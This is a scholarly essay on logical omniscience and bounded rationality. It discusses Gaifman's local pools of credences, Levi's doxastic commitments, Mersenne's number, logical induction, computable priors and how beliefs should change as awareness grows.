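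On this view, the mineral test would change the dealer's state of full belief, and Levi thinks such a change has to be justified by weighing the value of the information against the risk of error. A proof only helps her fulfil a commitment she already has. Hinzen, in *The mind we do not change*, describes this as Levi's distinction between inquiry and therapy. Therapy includes training and "prosthetic devices", and a computer that finds proofs would presumably count as one.

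Gaifman replies that mathematical inquiry competes for resources with any other inquiry. Suppose the dealer has one unmarked stone and one numbered stone. Both have passed the cheap test, and she can afford only one sure test. If each stone costs $100, testing either one saves her half a cent on average. If the unmarked stone costs $500, she should test that one. It would be strange to insist that she pay for the proof first because she is already committed to its conclusion.

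Levi needn't insist on this. He says that people have "some obligation" to fulfil their commitments when asked and, when they can't, to look for ways to become more able to. So a dealer may decide that a proof isn't worth pursuing today. But to decide this, she needs to know how likely the proof is to save her from a bad purchase. On Levi's theory, that probability is either 0 or 1, and she can't tell which.

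Olsson (2006) explains in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* that Levi's theory describes ideal states in which people have fulfilled all their commitments, and leaves how people can approach such a state to a separate study. Gaifman's theory could contribute to that study because it provides probabilities that a person can use before reaching the ideal state.

Olsson reports that Levi requires people to use the same standard of serious possibility in theoretical inquiry and in practical decisions. If the dealer treats "this number is composite" as impossible when she does mathematics, she can't treat it as a small risk when she buys a stone. So she can't use Levi's 0 or 1 for mathematics and Gaifman's 0.99995 for business.

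Levi also argues that there is no good place to stop once we start lowering the standard. Hinzen quotes him as saying that however far we trim the principles of rationality, some situations will be too complex or stressful for people to apply them, so the trimming "will continue until nothing of interest is left to carve out". Gaifman is open to this objection because, when his second version is accused of demanding too much, he answers by choosing a smaller pool. He can reply that the rules stay the same as the pool shrinks, but if the pool were small enough to excuse every mistake, those rules would constrain very little.

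Hinzen agrees with Levi that failing to act on a rational solution we clearly see is no reason to lower our standards. The dealer's situation is different, because she can't see whether the number is prime. Hinzen also cites Foley's complaint that theories of bounded rationality are hard to define except by how they depart from full rationality. This is less of a problem for Gaifman, whose theory has its own definition of coherence, which applies to whatever the pool contains.

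Olsson compares a commitment to believe something with a promise, and a person who breaks a promise has still made it. But people usually promise only what they have some chance of doing, whereas on Levi's view, anyone who fully believes the axioms of arithmetic is committed to the right value for digits of π that no computer will ever reach. Olsson himself thinks a theory of how commitments change is empty unless taking on a commitment makes a person at least somewhat more likely to fulfil it. He is thinking of philosophers who deny that people can decide what to believe, but his doubt seems even stronger for a digit that nobody can find out.

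A later approach emphasizes whose point of view we take. Skovgaard-Olsen's *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, the Preface Paradox, and Doxastic Commitments* uses the philosopher Robert Brandom's distinction between the commitments people acknowledge and the further ones that follow from them. The dealer acknowledges the axioms of arithmetic, and "this number is prime" follows from them. A mathematician who has the proof can tell her that she is committed to that claim, but until someone does, the commitment doesn't help her decide what to pay.

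### Good's stooge

Good suggested a way to have sensible probabilities about mathematics while keeping the ordinary theory of probability. A statistician estimates a mathematical constant, and her assistant, the "statistician's stooge", knows which constant it is but hides this from her.

For example, the stooge could scatter 1,000 random points over a square and count how many land inside a quarter circle whose radius is the side of the square. The chance that a point lands inside is π/4. He tells the statistician only that each trial succeeds with some unknown probability θ, and that 785 of the 1,000 trials succeeded. If she started with no preference among the values of θ from 0 to 1, she should now be about 95% confident that 4θ is between 3.03 and 3.24.

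This is ordinary statistics, because as far as she knows θ could have any value in that range. But if the stooge reveals that θ is π/4, the ordinary theory requires her to be certain of its exact value.

The dealer's equivalent is to leave the stone face down while a machine tests its number. As with the number in the envelope, under the ordinary theory she can keep her credence of 0.99995 only if she doesn't look, while under Gaifman's she can keep it even after looking.

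Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane objected to Good's method in 2012 because the statistician's opinion about the disguised quantity may be a poor guide to her opinion about the real one. The statistician in the example surely remembers that π is about 3.14, so her wide range for 4θ doesn't express what she thinks about π. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), they still associate the stooge with a failure of total evidence. They treat it as one of two existing replies to Savage's problem about the digits of π. The other, which Gaifman's first version adopts, is to relax the rule that credences must extend to every combination of sentences. They prefer a third approach, which measures degrees of incoherence.

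To see how far their objection affects the numbered stones, suppose that 500 of the 1,000 numbers are even. The dealer can see that large even numbers aren't prime, so she gives them credence 0, and she gives the odd ones 0.04 if she can't tell them apart in any other way. When a stone is face down, her credence that its number is prime should be the average of her credences for the 1,000 numbers, which is 0.02, but that isn't her credence for any particular number on the tray.

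But the same is true of minerals. If half of the unmarked stones are visibly the wrong colour, 0.02 no longer applies to a stone once she has seen it. So the objection doesn't distinguish the two cases. It is more serious for π, because the stooge didn't draw π at random from a known collection of constants. No such average therefore connects the statistician's opinion about θ with her opinion about π.

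### Does the dealer know that the number is prime?

Many mathematicians would agree that the dealer should be confident and buy the stone, but would deny that she knows the number is prime without a proof. Don Fallis challenged this attitude in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), arguing that mathematicians whose goal is truth have no good reason to reject probabilistic proofs altogether. Long conventional proofs can contain mistakes too, and a randomized test can be made less likely to be wrong than many accepted proofs.

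Alexander Paseau went further in *Knowledge of Mathematics without Proof* (2015). He argued that we can know a mathematical statement is true from evidence short of a proof, and that some of what mathematicians regard as deductive knowledge already depends on such evidence.

However, a high probability may not be enough for knowledge. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of 21,400 tickets can be 99.995% confident of losing, yet many philosophers deny that this person knows the ticket will lose. If the dealer's evidence is like that, she doesn't know that the number is prime. But she has the same kind of evidence that an unmarked stone is rare, so she doesn't know that either, and her lack of knowledge doesn't make it unreasonable to buy the stone.

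Kenny Easwaran defended the mathematicians' preference for proof on other grounds in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009). An ordinary proof is transferable: an expert can become convinced of the result just by going through the steps, without trusting the author. A list of ten bases that a number has passed isn't transferable, because the reader has to trust that the author chose them at random. The composite number 91, for example, passes with 18 bases. An author could publish ten of them, and every calculation would be correct even though 91 isn't prime.

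Easwaran's point identifies a difference between the two cases, since nobody expects a laboratory's report on a gem to be transferable. But it is about what mathematicians should accept from one another, and the dealer can choose the bases herself. A reader who distrusts a published list of bases can also choose new ones, just as a buyer who distrusts one laboratory can send the stone to another.

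## Mersenne's number: what happens when the pool grows, and what binds separate pools

If someone finds a factor of a number that the dealer bought as prime, the dealer's credence that it is prime has to fall to 0, and her other credences may have to change too. The conditions of local coherence apply to one pool at one moment, so they don't determine how she should revise her credences. Gaifman has a separate rule for this. He also discusses a number that was famously but wrongly believed to be prime, which makes a good test of the rule.

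### From Mersenne to Cole

Mersenne's number, M, is 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. The French friar Marin Mersenne was interested in it because of perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors. For example, 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. Euclid proved that if 2^p − 1 is prime, then 2^(p−1) × (2^p − 1) is perfect. With p = 3, this gives 4 × 7 = 28.

Mersenne listed eleven perfect numbers in 1644, in Chapter XIX of the preface to *Cogitata Physico-Mathematica*. The ninth is perfect only if M is prime. He can't have checked that M is prime by calculation, because he added that "not even an entire century" would be enough to test a number of 15 or 20 digits, and M has 21.

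He did have a reason. According to Archibald's *Mersenne's Numbers*, Mersenne published a rule in 1647 that if p is a prime exceeding an even power of 2 by at most 3, then 2^p − 1 is prime. The rule works for 5, 7, 17 and 19. Pietro Cataldi had already proved the cases of 17 and 19 by trial division. The next exponent the rule covers is 67 = 2^6 + 3. Some later mathematicians defended Mersenne by suggesting that 67 was a misprint for 61, which does give a prime, but Archibald points out that 67 itself fits the 1647 rule.

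Édouard Lucas found a way to test whether such numbers are prime without looking for factors. Décaillot, who has studied his work on primes, describes a version that starts with 3 and repeatedly squares the last term and subtracts 2, giving 3, 7, 47, 2207 and so on. The test needs only each term's remainder on division by 2^n − 1. When n is a prime that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, as 67 does, 2^n − 1 is prime exactly when it divides the (n − 1)th term.

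For n = 7 the number is 127, and the remainders are 3, 7, 47, 48, 16 and 0. The sixth is 0, so 127 is prime. For n = 11 the number is 2,047, and the tenth remainder is 1,034, so 2,047 is composite. The calculation does not give its factors, 23 and 89. For M the test takes 65 squarings of numbers with up to 21 digits, which is a lot of work by hand but would take far less than a century.

Dickson's *History of the Theory of Numbers* (1919) and MacTutor's *Perfect numbers* both date Lucas's proof that M is composite to 1876. Gaifman dates the refutation to 1903, when Frank Nelson Cole found the factors. The proof is usually dated to 1876, but there is a case for 1903. In 1877 Lucas was still describing a plan for a machine that would decide whether Mersenne had been right about M and some other numbers. In an 1891 book he stated, after what he called long calculations, that 2^89 − 1 was also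 composite. R. E. Powers showed in 1911 that it is prime.

Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, is accordingly cautious. He writes that Lucas's calculations "indicate" that both numbers are composite, and he calls the result for M a prediction. His own calculations with remainders of squares pointed the same way. He then ruled out every factor below sixteen million, and turned to writing M as a difference of two squares. This succeeded:

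M = 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783² = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Anyone can check the product with one long multiplication.

On Gaifman's approach, when a mathematician had to rule out that M was prime depends on their pool. Someone who had Lucas's theorem and all 65 steps had to have credence 0 that M was prime, even without knowing a factor. Someone who had only read Lucas's announcement could reasonably allow some chance of an arithmetic error. After 1903, a single line giving M's factors was enough for everybody.

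### Why the mistake did not spread

Mersenne accepted the ordinary truths of arithmetic, which are inconsistent with "M is prime". In standard logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. For example, if M is prime, then "M is prime or 2 + 2 = 5" is true. If M is also not prime, the first half is false, so 2 + 2 = 5. On the ordinary account of commitment, Mersenne was therefore committed to 2 + 2 = 5 and to every other sentence.

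Nobody would conclude from Mersenne's error that he couldn't be trusted to add. Gaifman's explanation is that the contradiction was beyond Mersenne's reach. The last steps of the argument are trivial, but they need "M is not prime", and every proof of that sentence uses sentences that Mersenne's pool didn't contain. Even the shortest proof requires the two factors. To find the smaller one, 193,707,721, by dividing by one prime after another, he would have had to try more than ten million primes.

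The mistake did spread where the proofs were short. Mersenne knew how to get a perfect number from a prime of this kind, so if he believed that M was prime, he had to be at least as confident that 2^66 × M was perfect. He put that number on his list, but it isn't perfect. The conditions of local coherence would lead us to expect this, because an error affects only what the person can derive from it.

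Gaifman uses bets to measure the strength of the belief, which put the credence between 0.95 and 100/101 (about 0.9901). Someone with a credence in this range should be willing to risk $95 to win $5 on M being prime, but not to risk $100 to win $1. In the ordinary theory, the only coherent credence for someone certain of arithmetic is 0, so that person should refuse both bets.

### The rule for enlargement

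An enlargement replaces a pool with a bigger one that contains it. Some of the old sentences may then gain local proofs, and Gaifman's rule is to conditionalize on those sentences. If E is their conjunction, the new credence in any item X of the old algebra is the old credence in X given E, or Cr(X and E)/Cr(E). The person treats a new proof much as one might treat a new observation. The rule fits the second version of the system, where "X and E" always has a credence.

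In Mersenne's case the rule does what we would want. Suppose a mathematician has credence 0.95 that Mersenne's 1647 rule is right. If it is wrong, she gives M and 2^257 − 1 each an independent 0.1 chance of being prime. (Mersenne's rule covers 257 because 257 = 2^8 + 1.) Her credence that M is prime is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955, and the same holds for 2^257 − 1.

Cole's multiplication now enters her pool, and "M is not prime" becomes provable. This refutes the rule of 1647, so when she conditionalizes on it, her credence that 2^257 − 1 is prime drops from 0.955 to 0.1, although nobody has done any calculation with that number. The drop is in the right direction, because 2^257 − 1 is composite. Maurice Kraitchik concluded this in 1922, though Archibald reports that he wouldn't guarantee the result, and D. H. Lehmer established it about ten years later.

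Rosa's case is less comfortable. She had credence 0.6 that the number on her card is a multiple of 1,001 (A) and credence 0.2 that it is a multiple of 7 (C). Suppose she spreads her credence over the four cases as in the middle column below. When she moves from pool 1 to pool 3, "if A then C" becomes provable, which excludes the case in which A is true and C is false. The other three cases had a total credence of 0.5, so she divides her credence in each by 0.5.

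| Case | Pool 1 | Pool 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A and not C | 0.5 | 0 |
| C and not A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Her credence in A falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and her credence in C rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The result is coherent, and she can have any credence from 0.2 to 0.4 in B, "N is a multiple of 91", which pool 1 did not contain.

But learning that multiples of 1,001 are multiples of 7 gives her no reason to think that her friend misread the card or made a mistake, so she shouldn't trust her friend so much less. If she went back to her reasons, she would keep the probability of A at 0.6 and raise that of C to about 0.66.

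Changing the four starting figures doesn't help much. If her credence in "A and C" is x, the rule gives A a new credence of x/(0.4 + x). Since x can't exceed her credence of 0.2 in C, the new credence in A is never above 1/3. In general, a proof of "if A then C" removes only cases in which A is true, so under this rule discovering a consequence of A can lower her credence in A but never raise it.

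A defender of the rule can answer that the problem lies in Rosa's starting credences. Anyone who gives 0.5 to "a multiple of 1,001 but not of 7" has put half of her confidence in an impossible case, and the rule takes no account of the inattention that led her to do so. I think this is a fair reply, but people who enlarge their pools have often been inattentive, so the rule will often be applied to such credences.

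The rule also doesn't solve Garber's puzzle about Einstein. If Einstein was already certain of the oddity in Mercury's orbit, he was also certain of "if my theory is true, Mercury's orbit has this oddity", since a conditional with a true second half is true. So proving the conditional removes no cases and changes no credences. Garber's scientist becomes more confident only by conditionalizing on a different sentence, "the theory implies the evidence", which isn't in Gaifman's algebra.

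### If Mersenne had been certain

Suppose Mersenne's credence that M is prime had been 1, which local coherence allowed because nothing in his pool refuted the claim. The rule is to conditionalize on "M is not prime" when Cole's factors enter the pool. His old credence in that sentence is 0, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. The bigger pool requires credence 0 that M is prime, but the rule doesn't provide credences for the rest of the algebra.

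A simple precaution is to forbid credences of 0 and 1 in anything that local proofs don't settle. Gaifman and Snir's complaint about dogmatism supports this. The formula can then fail only if the newly provable sentences contradict what the old pool already proved.

That can happen too, because Gaifman lets people accept theorems on the word of others. A reader of Lucas's book might have added "2^89 − 1 is composite" to her accepted axioms in 1891. Twenty years later she adds the lines of Powers's proof. Her pool now proves both that 2^89 − 1 is prime and that it isn't, and no credences satisfy the second version. She has to choose an axiom to withdraw, and a rule for enlarging the pool doesn't cover withdrawals. If she had given Lucas's claim a credence of 0.98 instead, she could have conditionalized.

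### An enlargement that the rule misses

Moving Rosa from pool 1 to pool 2 causes a different problem. Pool 2 adds B and its links to A and C, but neither A → C nor any other sentence from pool 1 has a local proof there. So Rosa has nothing to conditionalize on and keeps her credences of 0.6 in A and 0.2 in C.

But pool 2 requires Cr(A) ≤ Cr(B) ≤ Cr(C), and no credence in B is both at least 0.6 and at most 0.2. Rosa started with coherent credences, followed the rule and ended up incoherent. Neither this counterexample nor the repairs that follow are Gaifman's.

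One repair is to admit only pools in which A → C has a local proof whenever a chain of provable implications leads from A to C. Pool 2 is then excluded, and Rosa has to go straight to pool 3, where the rule works. This repair can make pools much larger. A chain of 1,000 sentences has 498,501 pairs that aren't neighbours, and each pair needs five further lines in the proof system used for Rosa, so the pool grows by about 2.5 million sentences. The repair also fails if the old pool contains A and C but not A → C, because the rule conditionalizes only on old sentences.

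Changing what counts as provable works better. The second version already makes A → C certain in pool 2 without a written proof, so Rosa can conditionalize on every combination of old sentences that the new algebra makes certain. She then gets 0.2 for A and 0.4 for C in both pool 2 and pool 3.

With this change the rule never leads from coherent credences to incoherent ones, as long as it doesn't require dividing by 0. Each case that survives from the old algebra is compatible with at least one case in the new algebra, so the person can pass that case's credence on to the new cases that fall under it. For example, Rosa can divide the 0.2 for "C and not A" between multiples of 91 and other multiples of 7 however she likes.

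The change doesn't help someone who prefers the first version, in which Rosa may respect the ordering of A and C and still be unsure of A → C. For that person, the rule still needs another way to choose among the credences that pool 2 allows, such as going back to the reasons for the old credences.

### Pools that overlap

People don't think about everything at once, so it is natural to give one person several pools for different subjects or occasions. When neither of two pools contains the other, the rule for enlarging a pool doesn't apply, and Gaifman states no condition that connects them.

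Separate pools give a better description of Sam, who knows that the library is closed on Tuesdays but sets off on a Tuesday to return a book. Suppose the pool he uses to plan his errands contains "it is Tuesday" and "the library is open today", and he gives the second a credence of 0.9. The pool he would use to answer a question about opening hours contains "if it is Tuesday, the library is not open today". Both pools can be coherent, and we no longer have to say that he has no opinion about whether the library is open. If a friend he meets on the way asks him about opening hours, he merges the pools. Two sentences he accepts then prove that the library is not open, and his credence that it is open drops from 0.9 to 0.

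With no condition linking the pools, however, Sam could also have credence 0.9 in "the library is open today" in one pool and 0.1 in another, and take bets at both prices. The obvious requirement is that a sentence should have the same credence in every pool that contains it, and so should any combination of shared sentences.

Agreement on shared sentences can link credences in separate pools. Suppose one pool contains A and B, with A → B accepted, and another contains B and C, with B → C accepted. If the pools agree about B, then Cr(A) ≤ Cr(B) in the first and Cr(B) ≤ Cr(C) in the second, so A can't be more credible than C, although no pool contains both.

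Separate pools must also still agree after one of them changes. Suppose the mathematician who trusts Mersenne's rule of 1647 thinks about M in one pool and about 2^257 − 1 in another, with the rule in both. When Cole's factors enter the first pool, her credence in Mersenne's rule drops to 0 there. Nothing has become provable in the second pool, so Gaifman's rule leaves her credence there at 0.95. To restore agreement, she must conditionalize the second pool on Mersenne's rule being false.

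If two pools agree in this way and merging them creates no new proofs, some joint assignment fits both. She can build one by treating the remaining sentences of the two pools as independent of each other, given each possible combination of truth values for the shared sentences. If merging does create new proofs, she can build the joint assignment and then conditionalize it on whatever has become certain, unless the joint assignment gives that credence 0.

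### Three pools with no joint assignment

Agreement is not enough when there are three pools. Suppose the gem dealer has three stones and reads a different laboratory report each morning. Monday's report states that exactly one of stones 1 and 2 is rare. Tuesday's states the same about stones 2 and 3, and Wednesday's about stones 1 and 3. She accepts each report but has no idea which stone in each pair is rare.

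Each day she uses a pool that covers only that day's two stones, and she gives each of its two possible cases a credence of 1/2. All three pools are coherent. Each stone appears in two of them, and her credence that it is rare is 1/2 in both, so the pools agree wherever they overlap.

Yet no assignment fits all three reports. If stone 1 is rare, stone 2 isn't, so stone 3 is. If stone 1 isn't rare, then by the same reasoning stone 3 isn't either. In both cases stones 1 and 3 are alike, which contradicts the remaining report.

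A bookmaker can profit from this. For each report, he sells her a ticket that pays $100 if the report is true. She is certain of each report on the day she reads it, so she pays $100 for each ticket, $300 in all. At most two of the reports can be true, so she gets back at most $200. No single pool contains enough information to reveal the loss.

Her three pools can conflict even if she accepts nothing false. At most two of the reports can be true, so in a joint assignment her credences in the three can add up to at most 2. If she has credence only 0.8 in each report, and still 1/2 in each stone, they add up to 2.4. The pools conflict whenever her credence in each report is above 2/3.

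We could require that some joint assignment fit all of a person's pools. This would rule out the dealer's credences, but it would also bring back much of the work that small pools were meant to avoid. Suppose, for example, that the exam officer with three slots has a separate small pool for each pair of exams that share a student. Every pool is coherent, and they all agree that each exam has a 1/3 chance of being in each slot. But a joint assignment exists only if the whole timetable is possible, and finding that out is as hard as before.

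The trouble arises because the pools form a loop. Without Wednesday's report, the dealer could give 1/2 to "only stone 2 is rare" and 1/2 to "only stones 1 and 3 are rare", which would fit both remaining pools. So a person whose pools form a chain only needs to keep neighbouring pools in agreement, as long as joining them creates no new proofs. But there is no reason to expect the subjects people think about to form a chain.

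### Constraining a whole sequence of beliefs

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) address changing beliefs with a single condition on an infinite sequence of daily credences, rather than conditions on each day's credences.

Logical induction treats credences as prices. Each day a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every sentence, and the share is worth $1 if the sentence is true. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems, and the set proved by day n is finite and never shrinks, rather like a growing pool. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader whose strategy a computer can work out in time that grows only as a power of n can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

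Suppose the process has proved A → C, but the prices still match Rosa's credences, at 60 cents for A and 20 cents for C. A trader can sell a share of A and buy a share of C, which brings in 40 cents. If A is true then C is too, so the share bought will be worth at least as much as the share sold. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat the deal every day and make an unlimited profit. A trader could profit from the dealer's three reports in the same way if each had a price of $1 forever, by selling one share of each every day for a total of $3 and never owing more than $2 on those three shares.

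A reasoner who satisfies the criterion must therefore correct such mistakes eventually. In the limit the credences are fully coherent, so every theorem has credence 1 and no sentence has a higher credence than its consequences. The criterion also leads a reasoner to learn patterns before proving them. If late digits of π are hard to predict, for example, the credence that a given one is 7 approaches 1/10. Gaifman's conditions permit that credence but don't favour it over others.

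The criterion also avoids the difficulty about certainty, because it doesn't require the reasoner to conditionalize. A price of $1 for "M is prime" can fall to $0 after a refutation without any division by 0.

In exchange, the criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day, since changing them on finitely many days never makes a sequence violate it. The belief states in Garrabrant and colleagues' construction list finitely many sentences and give 0 to all the others, so early on a sentence and its negation may both have credence 0. Gaifman would say that the reasoner has no credence in either. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical, with poor guarantees about how quickly its good properties appear.

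So the criterion doesn't constrain what Rosa believes this afternoon. It also allows Mersenne's belief in M, and would allow a mathematician to keep believing M for a million years after seeing Cole's multiplication, provided that the rest of the infinite sequence was satisfactory. Gaifman's conditions require her to give up M as soon as the multiplication is in her pool.

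## A coin run by a hidden algorithm: possibilities the pool left out

A mathematician who sees Cole's multiplication learns that something she thought possible is not. People also discover that something they had never considered may be true. Gaifman's example is Jack, who watches 50 tosses of a coin and judges them random. Someone then gives him an algorithm that correctly predicts the next 50 tosses. Most people in Jack's place would conclude that the coin follows the algorithm, but Jack can't reach this conclusion by conditionalization.

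Suppose Jack treats the tosses as independent, with equal chances of heads and tails. Let h be the hypothesis that the coin always follows the algorithm. Jack's credence that the algorithm correctly predicts the next n tosses is 1/2^n. If h is true, the algorithm does this for every n, so his credence in h can't exceed 1/2^n for any n. Since 1/2^n approaches 0 as n grows, his credence in h must be 0.

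His credence in the 50 results that the algorithm predicts is 2^−50, or about one in 1.1 quadrillion. Because this isn't 0, he can conditionalize on the results when they occur, but doing so can't raise his credence in h from 0. His credence that the algorithm will be right about the next toss is still 1/2, because he assumes that earlier tosses have no bearing on later ones. If his credence in h had started at one in a billion, the same 50 results would have raised it to about 0.999999.

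### Can Jack allow for every algorithm?

The obvious remedy is to give every algorithm some credence in advance. There are infinitely many, but Jack could list them and give the first a credence of 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, leaving 1/2 for the hypothesis that the tosses are random. He would need to see more correct predictions from an algorithm far down the list before he believed it.

However, Jack can't calculate these credences. Any list of all programs includes some that run forever without making a prediction, and no computer can identify them all.

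Gaifman and Snir proved that no cleverer scheme avoids the problem, using an idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Take any prior, meaning the credences someone has before the tosses, that a computer can calculate. Before each toss, work out the prior's credence in heads given the results so far. Choose tails if this credence is above 1/2, and heads otherwise. The resulting sequence follows an algorithm, but the prior never gives the next result more than an even chance. Its credence in the first n results is at most 1/2^n, so its credence that the coin follows this algorithm forever is 0. (A computer can't always tell whether a number is exactly 1/2 or slightly more, so their theorem allows a figure slightly above 1/2, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

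Laplace's rule of succession illustrates this, though the example isn't theirs. After k heads in n tosses, the rule gives heads a credence of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. This starts at 1/2, so we choose heads. It then rises to 2/3, so we choose tails, which brings it back to 1/2. If we continue this way, the tosses alternate between heads and tails forever, and someone who uses Laplace's rule will never spot this simple pattern.

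Gaifman and Snir generalized the result with the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies sets and functions by how many times their definitions in arithmetic must alternate between "for all" and "there is". Whatever a computer can calculate is at the lowest level, and each higher level includes everything below it and more. They showed that no prior at a given level gives positive credence to every rule for the coin at that level, but some prior at the next level does. So Jack could allow for every algorithm only by using a prior that no computer can calculate.

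Every prior in the hierarchy, however high, leaves out some consistent hypotheses. One is that the coin lands heads on toss n exactly when the nth sentence in a list of all arithmetical sentences is true. If a prior definable in arithmetic gave this hypothesis positive credence, we could use the prior to define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. So every such prior gives the hypothesis credence 0.

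Jack can do better with a narrower aim. If a computer can list a family of rules that all produce a prediction for every toss, some computable prior gives each of them positive credence. For example, he could give positive credence to every program that is cut off after a million steps per toss. Gaifman and Snir thought the trade-off might recur among computable priors. A function is primitive recursive if a program can calculate it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. Gaifman and Snir left open whether a primitive recursive prior could give positive credence to every primitive recursive rule.

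### What the 2026 results add

These levels describe only a prior's credences in statements about particular tosses and their combinations. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) point out in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that Gaifman and Snir had little choice about this restriction. Their theory makes every arithmetical truth certain, so by Tarski's theorem a prior over all sentences isn't at any level of the hierarchy. Mercier and his co-authors object that a prior definable only in this restricted sense covers hardly any of the mathematics that the richer language was supposed to provide.

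They therefore replace truth with provability, requiring credence 1 only in what follows from the standard axioms of arithmetic, and drop the condition that ties the credence in a general claim to its instances. Some priors that obey these weaker rules are just one level above the computable ones, which means that for any sentence, a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the credence. But nobody can tell when the estimates have settled or how far off the current one is.

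They also proved that no prior obeying these rules is computable. If one were, a computer could go through all the sentences of arithmetic, accepting each one or its negation so that the credence in everything accepted so far stayed above 0. The result would be a computable, consistent set of sentences that included the axioms and contained every sentence of arithmetic or its negation, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. No program can even produce lower bounds that converge to each credence. The credences in A and "not A" add up to 1, so lower bounds for one give upper bounds for the other, and having both would make the credences computable.

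Mercier and colleagues conclude that no computer or person can be logically omniscient about arithmetic. As a middle ground, they suggest requiring only that someone who has learned A and that A implies B can conclude B. This is close to the condition in Garber's system.

Gaifman's finite pools are another middle ground. Jack needs only finitely many credences for a pool, and a computer can always find a coherent set if one exists, though it may take a long time. But a finite pool can mention only finitely many algorithms, so Jack will leave out nearly all of them, and he has to be able to add one when it comes up.

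### Prime places and an empty seminar room

Jack at least gets new evidence after he hears about the algorithm. In a companion example, someone has a sequence of 0s and 1s that looks random, beginning 01101010001010001010. Fifteen of the first 50 places are 1s, so a reasonable first guess is that each place has a 0.3 chance of being a 1. The person then notices that the 1s fall exactly at the prime places (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on).

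Noticing the pattern should make this person abandon that guess. But they had already seen every digit, so they have no new digit to conditionalize on. The philosopher Clark Glymour's 1980 puzzle about Einstein and Mercury, which Garber tried to solve, has the same form. In that puzzle, though, Einstein already had a theory and found that it implied the old evidence, whereas this person has only just thought of the theory.

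Gaifman's other example is a seminar with eight members. Each is absent one time in six, and the organiser treats their absences as independent. One day nobody comes. On her assumptions, the probability of this was (1/6)^8, or 1 in 1,679,616. A particular ticket in a lottery with 1,700,000 tickets has a slightly smaller chance of winning, yet nobody thinks the draw must have been fixed when the winning number is announced. But the organiser will immediately suspect that the seminar has moved or that she has the wrong day.

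The difference depends on whether some alternative would have made the event much more likely. A small probability can't explain it, because the lottery result was even less likely than the empty room. Suppose the organiser had given a credence of 1/1,000 to a mix-up that would keep everyone away. Seeing the empty room would raise that credence to about 0.9994. Now suppose we give the same credence to the lottery being fixed, but have no idea which ticket it would favour. The winning ticket is then no more likely under a fixed draw than under a fair one, so our credence stays at 1/1,000.

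Most organisers don't think about mix-ups beforehand. If the organiser's pool didn't include that possibility, conditionalization would leave her certain that eight people had independently failed to turn up. In practice she abandons the assumption of independence, which she may never have noticed making.

### What does Jack believe?

Gaifman concludes that every perspective is local. People assign probabilities within a limited range of possibilities, and an event can lead them to change that range. So "what X believes at time t" has a definite meaning only relative to a perspective. Levi's theory, by contrast, gives each person a single standard of serious possibility at a time.

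While Jack is recording the first 50 tosses, it seems right to say he believes they are random. But if he were certain of this, he should be willing to bet that no algorithm will predict the coin forever, risking his savings to win a penny. He would probably refuse. We could say that he was never certain, or that the offer made him think of possibilities he had been ignoring. On Gaifman's view, the second description can be correct, in which case his earlier certainty belonged to the perspective he was using at the time.

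A credence of 0 is also different from having no credence. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, notes that someone who gives an event probability 0 is certain that it won't happen and would bet everything on that, whereas someone who is unaware of the event has no attitude to it or to its negation. If h is missing from Jack's pool, he has no attitude to h, and the calculation that gave h a credence of 0 shows only what his assumptions about the coin would imply if he applied them to h.

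Agreement between people depends on perspective too. Gaifman and Snir proved that, under general conditions, two people whose priors give 0 to the same sentences will almost certainly come to agree as their shared evidence grows. Jack and a friend who gave h a credence of one in a billion don't meet this condition. After the 50 successes, the friend is nearly certain of the next toss, while Jack, if he only conditionalizes, still gives it an even chance.

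Gaifman's rule for enlarging a pool doesn't help Jack, because hearing of the algorithm doesn't make anything he could already express provable. If h was outside his pool, he has to choose a credence for it, and if he gave it 0, he has to raise it by some means other than conditionalization. So some changes of perspective are not conditionalizations, and Gaifman's rule covers only part of what happens when people extend the range of their thoughts.

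### Rules for new possibilities

Philosophers and economists call this kind of change awareness growth. The best-known rule for it is Reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. Under this rule, the ratios between old credences should stay the same. Suppose Jack gives 0.6 to a fair coin, 0.3 to one that favours heads and 0.1 to one that favours tails. If he now gives 0.2 to the algorithm, the others should shrink to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. The rule doesn't determine how much the new possibility gets.

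*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) adds a conditionalization step to the rule, since people who become aware of a possibility often take in information at the same time. This suggests a way to handle the prime places. The person goes back to the credences they had before seeing any digits, gives the prime-place rule one in a billion, shrinks the rest in proportion, and conditionalizes on the 50 digits. The prime-place rule then gets about 0.99995. The weakness is that the person has to choose the figure of one in a billion with hindsight. Any 50 digits fit some rule, and only a simple rule would have deserved that much credence beforehand.

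But the ratio rule fails for the seminar. Suppose the organiser realises the night before that a rail strike might keep everyone at home, and wants to give this a credence of 1/1,000. "Nobody comes" and "someone comes" are both old possibilities, and one of them must be true, so keeping their ratio means keeping both credences. Her credence in a strike that keeps everyone at home could then be at most 1/1,679,616, the credence she gave to an empty room.

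In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask how far the Bayesian preference for conservative change extends to new possibilities. They defend a restricted rule that keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities only if the new one excludes both or doesn't favour either. "Someone comes" and "eight people are absent for separate reasons" both exclude an empty room caused by a strike, so their probabilities both fall slightly but keep the same ratio, leaving 1/1,000 for the strike.

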